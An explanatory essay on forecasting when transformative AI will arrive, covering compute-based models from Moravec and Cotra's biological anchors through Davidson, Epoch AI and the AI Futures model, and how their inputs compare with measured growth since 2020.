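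In 1999 Moravec also expected that by 2010 a person-sized robot with a lizard's abilities, running at 5,000 MIPS, would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. No household robot could do all of this in 2010, even though 5,000 MIPS was only five times the speed of a high-end desktop computer in 1999. Moravec had said it would count against him if robots still lacked some skills after their computers had matched the whole brain. Continual learning, which Javed calls an algorithmic gap, may be one such skill.

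On the other reading, hardware held the field back. Moravec argued that AI research had stood still for thirty years because its computers had got no faster. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because researchers kept moving to cheaper machines. Once they had faster ones, learning began to replace hand-written rules. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed letter features at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 MIPS. Moravec's argument is very close to the one Sutton made in his essay 21 years later.

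Neural networks are the best case for this reading, though in 1991 Moravec himself listed them among the 1980s fads that produced simple demonstrations and then failed on real problems. Researchers had developed convolutional networks by the late 1980s. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, ran on two graphics cards made for video games during training. The old idea worked once the hardware was cheap enough. But AlexNet also used newer training techniques and more than a million labeled photographs, so faster chips were only part of the explanation.

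Hanson suspected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. He wrote that chess, vision and speech had improved along with hardware, but that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing speed. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, where faster chips would not obviously help. Moravec replied that human intuition needs enormous speed and knowledge, and he expected commercial robots to drive the work of acquiring that knowledge. Language models instead got much of their knowledge from text. Fast hardware and the internet both made that possible, but a forecaster in 1998 could not have worked out from chip prices how much usable text there would be.

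*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says that forecasts based on the brain have "a surprisingly good track record" compared with what most people at the time would probably have said. Moravec reported that many long-time AI researchers expected human-level machines to take a few centuries, and forecasts of the late 2020s or 2040 may well be closer. But those dates haven't arrived yet, so only the hardware forecasts can be checked. If AGI arrives in the late 2020s, Kurzweil will have been right about the date even though he overestimated 300-fold how much computing power $1,000 would buy.

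## How do modern models turn compute trends into a date?

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated when a computer would be fast enough to run a mind, but they didn't count the computation needed to train one. The best-known forecast that counts training compute is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. Cotra estimated how much compute training transformative AI (TAI) would take and when a developer might be able to afford it. She defined TAI much as Epoch AI later did, but she had in mind a single model running in many copies.

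For each future year, Cotra's method compares the compute required to train transformative AI (TAI) with the compute some developer would be able and willing to buy. The required compute falls as algorithms improve, and the available compute rises as spending grows and chips get cheaper. The probability of TAI by a given year is the chance that available compute exceeds required compute by then. Dividing the required compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives the same date as multiplying the available compute by that gain, so the method is equivalent to the effective-compute calculation.

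### The six anchors

Nobody knows how much compute training would take, so Cotra made six guesses, each anchored to something in biology and based on the algorithms of 2020. Her weight for each anchor is the probability she gave to its range being right. The last two columns show how quickly she expected better algorithms to halve the compute required, and by how much they could reduce it in total.

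| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Halving time | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
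| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| More than any anchor predicts | none given | 10% | none | none |

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years. That is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Cotra set the requirement about 1,000 times higher, partly because AI models learn from far more data than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, for example, learned from about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading. She still found the hypothesis unlikely because it implied that a company could probably have trained TAI already for between $30 million and $1 billion. She thought somebody would have done so if it were possible.

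For the same reason, she ruled out requirements below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of anything up to 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, raised its median from 10^27 to 10^28, and barely affected most of the other anchors.

For the evolution anchor, she added up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. That is about 300 million times the total implied by Moravec's figure of 10^18 "survival experiments", so evolution constrains the answer only loosely.

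The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They don't count any computation that happened in nature. Cotra estimated the size of a brain-like model and then used scaling laws to work out what training it would cost:

1. The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Human engineering tends to be less efficient than evolution's, so the model needs about 10^16 per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second.
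2. Networks in 2020 had a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. At that ratio, the model has about 3 × 10^14 parameters.
3. The number of training examples grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10^13 examples.
4. Each example lasts for the "effective horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

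training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Multiplying these central values gives 10^29 FLOP for each second of horizon. Her published medians, which come from full probability distributions, are closer to 10^30. A medium horizon has a median of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, which gives the 3 × 10^34 FLOP in the table.

The horizon was her biggest source of uncertainty. Her short range runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium range to about 12 days, and the long range to 32 years. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, so its horizon is very short. Learning to pick up new skills over months, as people do, might require examples that each last for months. But developers might find shortcuts, such as using human feedback to train an AI for distant goals, just as adults reward children for brushing their teeth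 long before anyone sees the benefit.

The effective horizon depends heavily on how training is divided among skills, as a simple calculation in the report shows. Suppose a fixed share of the training goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. An 80% share gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while a 20% share gives 4.4 years and requires about 150,000 times as much training compute. Cotra initially expected long horizons to dominate but became very uncertain.

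The genome anchor uses the same formula with only 750 million parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome, and a horizon of between one and 32 years. Evolution optimized compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could search for something equally compact. She doubted they could do this quickly. If the idea worked, training a model with a mouse's ability to learn would have cost only about $2 million in 2020, but nobody had such a model.

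Cotra put 10% on the possibility that the evolution anchor is too low. She thought 25% would be defensible but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50%. AlphaStar's training run used less compute than she estimated animals performed in one second of evolution, yet it could do far more than the earliest animals. When she converted compute into dates, she assumed that TAI would not arrive before 2100 if the anchor was too low.

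### From the anchors to 2052

To estimate the compute budget, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after falling by a factor of about a million. She expected spending on the largest training run to jump from a few million dollars in 2020 to about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based that limit on projects such as Apollo and the Manhattan Project.

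Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report estimates a 10% chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100, according to *grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the report. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision, and considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

The basic arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. The largest training runs of 2020 used about 10^23 FLOP, so a requirement of 10^35 leaves a gap of 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains log₁₀ 3.6, or 0.556 orders of magnitude, each year:

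12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years

That would put TAI in late 2041. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives this growth rate as the one Cotra expected. But her own assumptions imply slower growth from 2025 on. Spending then grows 1.41-fold a year, compute per dollar 1.32-fold, and algorithmic efficiency between 1.26-fold and 1.41-fold for every anchor except the lifetime one. Multiplied together, these give growth of 2.4-fold to 2.6-fold a year, so 12 orders of magnitude take 28 to 32 years. This result is close to her median partly by luck, since the calculation leaves out both the jump in spending before 2025 and the later limits on growth.

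AlphaStar used 10^23 FLOP at a cost of about $1 million, or 10^17 FLOP per dollar. By 2044, the price of computation would have halved 9.6 times, so a dollar would buy about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. Spending would have reached its limit, about $430 billion if the US economy grew 3% a year from $21 trillion, which would buy about 3.3 × 10^31 FLOP. The medium-horizon requirement would have fallen 1,000-fold, from 3 × 10^34 to 3 × 10^31 FLOP, so 2044 is the first year in which a developer could afford it. In the full model, progress slows gradually as it approaches each limit, which makes the date later.

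To show how much algorithms matter, the next table repeats the calculation, changing only the halving time and the limit on algorithmic progress. The shorter halving time, 16 months, is the one Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition.

| Halving time of the requirement | Limit on total reduction | First affordable year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| 16 months | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
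| 2 years | none | 2042 |
| 16 months | none | 2039 |

With the limit in place, faster algorithmic progress doesn't change the date. The compute requirement reaches its lowest point in 2033 instead of 2040, but developers still have to wait until they have enough money and chips to meet it. If the limit were gradual, faster progress would bring the date forward a little. The assumed limit can therefore matter as much as the assumed rate of progress, though the rate gets more attention.

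### Where uncertainty about algorithms enters

The medians of the six anchors in Cotra's model span 13 orders of magnitude, and each anchor has a wide distribution. But each has only one halving time and one limit, so the model has no scenario in which the medium-horizon requirement halves every year, or every four years. Most of Cotra's uncertainty is therefore about what 2020 algorithms could do, and very little is about how quickly researchers would improve them.

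Cotra chose the halving times by judgment. In a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes, she said she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her model. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months and from estimates of 13 to 36 months in other areas of computing. She then chose slower rates because researchers can directly reduce the compute a network needs to classify images, but can't do this for a transformative model that nobody has trained. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She expected many readers to choose different numbers, and some to prefer faster ones.

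These rates cover only incremental progress. In the same passage she also described breakthroughs that take a task from practically impossible to "broadly feasible". Her model estimates how much compute researchers would need to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, given about two to five years to work out the design. It does not predict when breakthroughs might happen. If an idea is missing, the estimate is higher because developers have to make up for it with more compute.

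This conversion assumes that enough compute can substitute for any missing idea. That is reasonable for ideas that make training more efficient, but harder to defend for ideas that make training possible in the first place. Cotra acknowledged that the standard training method, which improves a network through many small adjustments, might get stuck in bad solutions however long it runs. If no affordable amount of compute would make 2020 methods work, the scenario falls in her 10%, which she counted as no TAI this century, even though somebody might find the missing idea in 2035.

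Go illustrates this conversion. Winning with 1997 methods might have required 3.6 billion times Deep Blue's speed, the threshold for looking 12 moves ahead, if searching that deeply would have worked at all. AlphaGo won with about 7,500 times Deep Blue's speed, so better ways to judge positions reduced the required speed by a factor of nearly 500,000. A model that assumed a fixed halving time would have spread that reduction evenly over the years, so it could have given the right date only by chance.

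Cotra's model also converts continual learning, the piece Sutton says is missing, into a compute requirement. Cotra saw that models in 2020 were poor at learning new skills quickly, but she thought they might simply be too small. The long-horizon anchor estimates that this ability would require about 10^38 FLOP. If Javed is right that the obstacle is algorithmic, the requirement might be far higher, or no amount of compute might be enough. A good idea could also reduce the requirement far below 10^38 FLOP.

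### Making algorithmic progress depend on research

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model in 2023 that kept a compute threshold but dropped the fixed rate of algorithmic progress. His central threshold was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, somewhat above Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. He wanted to study the period before AI reaches that threshold, when AI systems can already do part of the research that improves AI.

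*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes how Davidson did the calculation. He divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and assumed that systems with more effective compute can do more of them. He thought an AI that can do all of the tasks would probably need about four orders of magnitude more effective compute than one that can do 20% of them, though the gap could be anywhere from one to nine. As the gap closes, AI systems do more of the research, so algorithms improve faster and effective compute grows faster still.

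Davidson converted research into better software with a "semi-endogenous" growth model, a tool economists use for technologies that get harder to improve as they advance. In a simplified form:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × (research input)^λ ÷ (efficiency already reached)^β

Research input combines researchers, AI systems that do research, and compute for experiments. The exponent λ is below one if doubling research input less than doubles the output. The exponent β is above zero if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and in that case efficiency grows steadily only if research input keeps growing. By using fixed halving times, Cotra therefore implicitly assumes that research input will keep growing at the right pace.

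A sample calculation shows how strong the feedback could be. Suppose 20,000 researchers double software efficiency in two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. If doublings are 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, each takes 4 million researcher-years. But a developer with enough compute to train AGI could then run perhaps 100 million copies of it. If each copy did the work of one researcher, the copies could finish a doubling in less than a month.

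That assumes the copies don't slow each other down or run out of chips for experiments. Davidson allowed for such bottlenecks with a parameter that limits how far extra AI labor can make up for tasks AI can't yet do. He set it using examples from other parts of the economy, none of which involved a workforce close to 100 million AI researchers. With his settings, going from AI that could do 20% of human jobs to AI that could do all of them takes about three years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 as his original date for AGI, while *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives a median of 2043.

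Davidson's model draws its inputs from probability distributions, so the rate of algorithmic progress varies between simulations as well as over time. Investment jumps once investors recognize what AI can do. But the model still measures progress on a single scale of effective compute, so a missing idea can delay progress only by making research less productive or raising the threshold.

GATE, the economic model from Erdil and colleagues, works in much the same way. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it sets the training requirement with Cotra's method and makes software progress depend on research effort that AI gradually automates. Investment in AI also responds to what AI produces, so spending on compute is partly a result of the model, whereas Cotra assumed how it would grow. With median settings, GATE predicts AGI in 2034. Like Davidson's model, it does not include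 a date at which someone has to discover something new.

### A threshold from scaling laws

In 2023, Epoch AI tried to avoid comparisons with the brain. Its Direct Approach starts from how well language models imitate human writing. Epoch reasoned that if a model could write scientific papers that an expert judge could not tell apart from those of human scientists, it could probably do the kind of work that speeds up economic growth.

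Scaling laws give an estimate of how much compute this would take. The Direct Approach uses a formula for a model's prediction error:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that remains even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow, which brings the model's writing closer to human writing, so a judge needs to read a longer passage to tell the difference. The model has reached the threshold when that passage is as long as a scientific paper.

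Epoch AI didn't know how long that passage should be. In an internal poll, its staff gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. A token is about three quarters of a word, and a typical paper has about 5,600 tokens. They also had to guess how much slower people are than an ideal judge at spotting the difference, and settled on a median estimate of 53 times. They called this perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

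Such guesses greatly affect the compute estimate. The length of passage an ideal judge needs is inversely proportional to the model's excess error, the part above E. With the central values of α and β (0.34 and 0.28), cutting the excess error tenfold takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, if developers divide it optimally between model size and data. The two ends of the range for passage length are therefore about 13 orders of magnitude apart in compute, as far apart as Cotra's lowest and highest medians. Although the formula comes from experiments, the threshold is not much more certain than one based on brains.

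Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound because someone might find a more efficient way to automate reasoning than imitating people at enormous scale. To allow for this, it lowered each threshold by two sevenths of its distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, so a threshold of 10^32 FLOP became 10^30. The model therefore represents a possible efficiency breakthrough as a lower threshold, without giving the breakthrough a date. The bound still assumes that a large enough model that imitates people could eventually do the work.

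The model treats ordinary algorithmic progress more flexibly than Cotra's does. For each simulation, it draws a yearly rate based on progress in computer vision, where the central estimate was a 2.5-fold improvement a year. It multiplies that rate by a second random number, since potentially transformative models might improve faster or slower than vision systems. The rate then stays constant until efficiency approaches a limit, also random, with a median of about five orders of magnitude. Progress is therefore fast in some simulations and slow in others, but no simulation has a decade of little progress followed by a sudden jump.

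Epoch AI's model gives a median date of 2029 for transformative AI (TAI), with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. Epoch AI described the model as an illustration of what well-informed extrapolation would predict, not as its researchers' overall view. It also noted that such models can exaggerate the chance of very late dates because they leave out the economic forces behind the trends.

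### Starting from what AI can already do

The AI Futures model, released in December 2025, replaces both the brain and the imitation test with measurements of actual AI systems. METR, a research organization, tests AI models on mostly software tasks and estimates their time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled human) that a model completes at a stated success rate. The AI Futures model extrapolates the trend in time horizons to estimate how much effective compute a far more capable system would need.

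Modern models first forecast an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. Forecasters have to decide how long a time horizon such a system would need, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a guess. The trend shows how fast systems are improving at certain tasks, but not what time horizon would be enough to replace a whole coding staff. The model's developers still prefer this approach to comparisons with the brain, because they can check the starting point and the recent trend against real systems.

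The model's developers also let the trend speed up or slow down instead of extending it at a constant rate. The growth of compute, researchers and data could slow as AI companies run short of chips, money or energy. AI could also speed up its own development. And each doubling of the time horizon might become easier than the last. A system that beats people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon, so the model's developers think the trend must eventually curve upward. Users of the model can instead choose a steady exponential, or one that slows down.

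After the automated coder, the next stage in the model depends on "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick good experiments and learn from the results. Better coding lets a company run experiments sooner, but the company soon runs short of compute for them. Better taste gets more progress out of each experiment. Once an AI matches the best human researcher at this, the whole research process can run without people. The model's date depends on compute for both training and experiments, but a forecaster could not get it from hardware trends alone, because more than half of the progress toward AGI comes from software in most simulations.

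Eli Lifland, one of the developers, got a median of late 2030 with his own settings, then moved it to mid-2032 by judgment. His 80% range runs from 2027 to 2085. He made the adjustment mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of data, since the model assumes that data improves in step with algorithms. Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer, thinks the two most plausible limitations of current methods are in continual learning and learning from less data. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had come only a small part of the way to human level on either, or if both were only a few years away.

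The five models differ most in how they set the threshold and produce algorithmic progress:

| Model | Threshold | Compute growth | Algorithmic progress | Room for a needed breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Six anchors, with medians from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | Fixed trends in price and spending, up to limits | One fixed halving time and limit per anchor | Higher threshold, plus a 10% chance that no anchor is enough, counted as no TAI before 2100 |
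| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Centered on 10^36 FLOP | Speeds up as investment rises and AI helps improve hardware | Comes from research effort, increasingly by AI | Higher threshold or less productive research |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Upper bound from scaling laws, adjusted downward | Extrapolated trends, with a limit on spending | Random rate for each simulation, steady up to a random limit | None for an idea that imitation at scale can't replace |
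| GATE (2025) | Cotra's method | Investment responds to the economy | Comes from research effort, increasingly by AI | Higher threshold or less productive research |
| AI Futures (2025) | Time horizon judged sufficient to automate coding | Can slow as inputs run short | Comes from coding, research taste and experiments | Developers adjust the date by judgment |

The dates don't all refer to the same event. Cotra's 2052 is when training TAI becomes affordable, and Lifland's 2032 is when AI can replace programmers at one company. An automated coder could arrive by 2032 while continual learning remains unsolved. The coder might then help researchers solve that problem sooner, which the newer models can partly represent as faster research. But none of the five models estimates how long it would take to find a specific missing idea.

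## How have these models fared since 2020?

Cotra and Davidson had to estimate how quickly developers would raise their spending, computation would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. Epoch AI has since measured all three rates. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the forecasts with these measurements. He thinks Cotra got most of her assumptions right but put AGI about twenty years too late, mainly because of one number.

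### Cotra's and Davidson's inputs

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and on the price of computation. Neither allowed for growth in the length of training runs, which has been about 1.4-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates 3 times for language models.

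The expected 3.6-fold growth included 1.3-fold algorithmic progress, which leaves about 2.8-fold growth in physical compute. The measured 10.7-fold growth combines 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with 3-fold algorithmic progress. (The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.) In orders of magnitude, faster algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap between expected and measured growth.

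The earlier example had a gap of 12 orders of magnitude between the largest training runs of 2020 and a requirement of 10^35 FLOP. At the measured rate, it takes about half as long to close:

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 = 12 ÷ 1.03 = 11.7 years

The date moves from late 2041 to the second half of 2031. Correcting algorithmic progress alone gives 8.3-fold growth and a date of early 2033, which is consistent with Alexander's claim that this one change would have brought Cotra very close. Cotra had lowered the rate she took from Hernandez and Brown, but even their figure of about 1.7-fold a year would have left a wait of 18 years. Alexander calls their image-recognition test an easy task and cites later research in which the apparent speed of progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

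In Cotra's full model, her limits on algorithmic progress would have canceled most of this correction. With threefold yearly progress, the hand calculation for her medium-horizon anchor still gives 2044 with the limit, compared with 2033 without it. The limits now also look too low. Threefold yearly progress since 2020 compounds to roughly a thousandfold by the end of 2026, which is well beyond the 100-fold she allowed for two of her anchors and about equal to her limit for the medium horizon. This comparison assumes that gains measured on language models carry over to a transformative system, which she doubted.

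Her spending forecast did well up to 2025. She expected a $1 billion training run that year, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that xAI's Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. But she expected spending to double only every two years after 2025, and so far it seems to be growing much faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures are company totals, so the cost of the largest single run may have grown more slowly.

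On hardware, Cotra's growth rate was more accurate than her starting point. In 2020 she forecast that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, and two years later she raised this to 3.8 × 10^18. Hadshar gives Cotra's reasons in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. A newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one she had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were getting about half of a chip's rated speed where she had assumed a third. Together these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 14. When effective compute grows tenfold a year, an error of that size moves the forecast date by only about a year, whereas an error in the growth rate gets larger every year.

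### The 2022 tournament

In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held from June through October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people outside Cotra's circle about some of the same inputs. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median answers into inputs for Cotra's model. The table shows them as yearly growth rates alongside Epoch AI's measurements.

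| Input | Cotra, from 2025 | Superforecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32-fold | 1.18-fold | 1.49-fold |
| Cost of the largest training run | 1.41-fold | 1.09-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.22- to 1.41-fold | 1.54-fold | 3-fold |

The measurements cover only recent years, while most of the forecasts run to 2050 or 2100, so the slower growth rates they predict could still prove right on average. That is unlikely for the superforecasters' spending forecast. They expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, and their growth rate implies about $300 million in 2050, a figure that Grok 4's training cost passed in 2025. Some participants had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for years and that the faster trend could not last.

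The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithmic progress, though their question covered only image recognition. With their median inputs, her model gives a 20% chance of affordable TAI by 2050 and a median date of about 2090. Hadshar found that the spending forecast was the biggest reason for the difference. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave TAI, which the survey defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year, a 3.75% chance by 2070, compared with about 35% from Cotra's model with their inputs.

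Superforecasters and domain experts also underestimated what AI systems would be able to do. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three language-model benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts.

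Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. This gives some support to extrapolating compute over a few years. But the Forecasting Research Institute points out that simple algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

### Crox's update of Davidson's model

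Alexander draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who reran Davidson's model with newer data. Crox found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original model. Alexander gives these rates as 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold.

The two expected rates differ because Crox used the default settings of Davidson's interactive model, while Alexander gives one figure for Cotra and Davidson together. Both rates include similar algorithmic progress, so nearly all of the difference comes from physical compute, which grows about twofold a year in Davidson's settings and 2.8-fold in Alexander's figure. For the measured rate, both use threefold algorithmic progress, but Crox takes Epoch AI's direct estimate of four- to fivefold growth in training compute, while Alexander gets 3.6-fold by multiplying separate trends in spending, prices and training time. The next table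 applies each rate to the gap of 12 orders of magnitude, and adds the fivefold growth on Epoch AI's current dashboard.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Davidson's settings) | 30.2 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold (Alexander's figure for both models) | 21.6 | 2041 |
| 10.7-fold (Alexander's measured figure) | 11.7 | 2031 |
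| 12-fold (Crox's measured figure) | 11.1 | 2031 |
| 15-fold (current dashboard, with threefold algorithms) | 10.2 | 2030 |

The choice between the measured rates hardly affects the date, whereas the choice between the two expected rates shifts it by nine years.

Crox also changed the threshold. Davidson had assumed that going from AI that can automate 1% of tasks to AI that can automate all of them takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Crox put the best systems of late 2024 at about 10^27 effective FLOP, measured against 2022 algorithms, and judged that they could automate 2.5% of AI research and development. Continuing along Davidson's curve from that point, he reached full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36. He ran the model with each change separately and then with both:

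| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective compute | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built three scenarios, with dates from 2026 to 2035 and a mean of about 2030. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers, but those numbers alone moved the forecast only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from lowering the threshold to 2.5%, a figure Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible, and said that 0.25% or 15% would change the forecast substantially.

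His most aggressive scenario, which assumed that 2024 systems could automate 10% of research tasks, had AI automating every task by the end of 2026. That deadline is now close. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for employees. His central scenario, with full automation around 2028, could still prove correct.

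### What a corrected model proves

Alexander finds this history encouraging, because a 2020 model looks valuable six years later once two of its numbers are corrected. But he judges the corrected date by what forecasters now believe, writing that 2030 "matches the current vibes". Nobody can yet compare that date with the actual arrival of AGI. Forecasters who use Epoch AI's growth rates will tend to agree with a model that uses the same rates, whether or not its date is right.

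Correcting a model in hindsight involves choosing which numbers to correct. Alexander defends Cotra by arguing that she had little choice about algorithmic progress, since Hernandez and Brown's was almost the only study available. She had more choice about the threshold, so if she had started with threefold progress and found 2033 implausibly soon, she could have moved the date back by giving more weight to the long-horizon and evolution anchors.

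A forecast made at the time would be better evidence than a model corrected later. Kokotajlo recalls changing the numbers he disagreed with in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that a method that can give 2030 as easily as 2050 may only reflect its user's intuitions, and Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his. If AGI arrives around 2030, his version will have predicted it about a decade ahead. Crox's corrected model dates from 2025, so its record starts then.

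Thresholds are harder to check than growth rates. Nobody can confirm a threshold until the target system exists, but developers can rule out a low one by passing it without producing that system. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP. Assuming threefold algorithmic progress per year since mid-2020, that is equivalent to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The median of Cotra's lifetime anchor was 10^28 FLOP, and Grok-3 did not transform the economy, so the lower half of that anchor looks wrong. The short-horizon anchor matters more because it had a weight of 20% in her forecast, while the lifetime anchor had little. Its median is 10^31 FLOP, which a training run would pass in late 2027 at 10.7-fold annual growth.

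Alexander thinks the evidence has ruled out a horizon of seconds, because METR's tests show AI completing tasks that take people hours, and AGI still isn't here. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon concerns feedback during training. A model that gets feedback on every word might still learn to finish a task lasting several hours, so one can't infer the training horizon from the task length.

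### Compute and capability since 2010

A compute forecast, however accurate, can help date AI only if compute tracks what AI can do. Over the long run, the two have risen together. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP in 2012, training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 in 2020, and training Grok-3 took more than 200 million times as much as AlexNet. During those years, AI went from labeling photographs to writing working programs.

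That relationship is difficult to quantify because an image classifier and a chatbot can't take the same tests. Ranking models by compute can also place a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI lists 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and 1.1 × 10^20, about a seventeenth as much, for the stronger AlphaZero.

Some of the data are also circular. Companies often keep training details secret, so researchers sometimes estimate a model's compute from its performance. Epoch AI did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and marked the result as low-precision. When a chart includes such estimates, those points are not independent evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores.

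The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks to put models from recent years on a common scale. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since then, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

Growth in training compute did not speed up to match, and the best models fell behind the trend of fivefold growth a year. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Fivefold yearly growth would have meant 56 times as much. Growth in AI chip sales also slowed. The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

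Part of the explanation is that reasoning models use extra compute while they answer. The rest is that developers found a better use for the training compute they had.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT models up to GPT-4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that, on that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. GPT-5 was still better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

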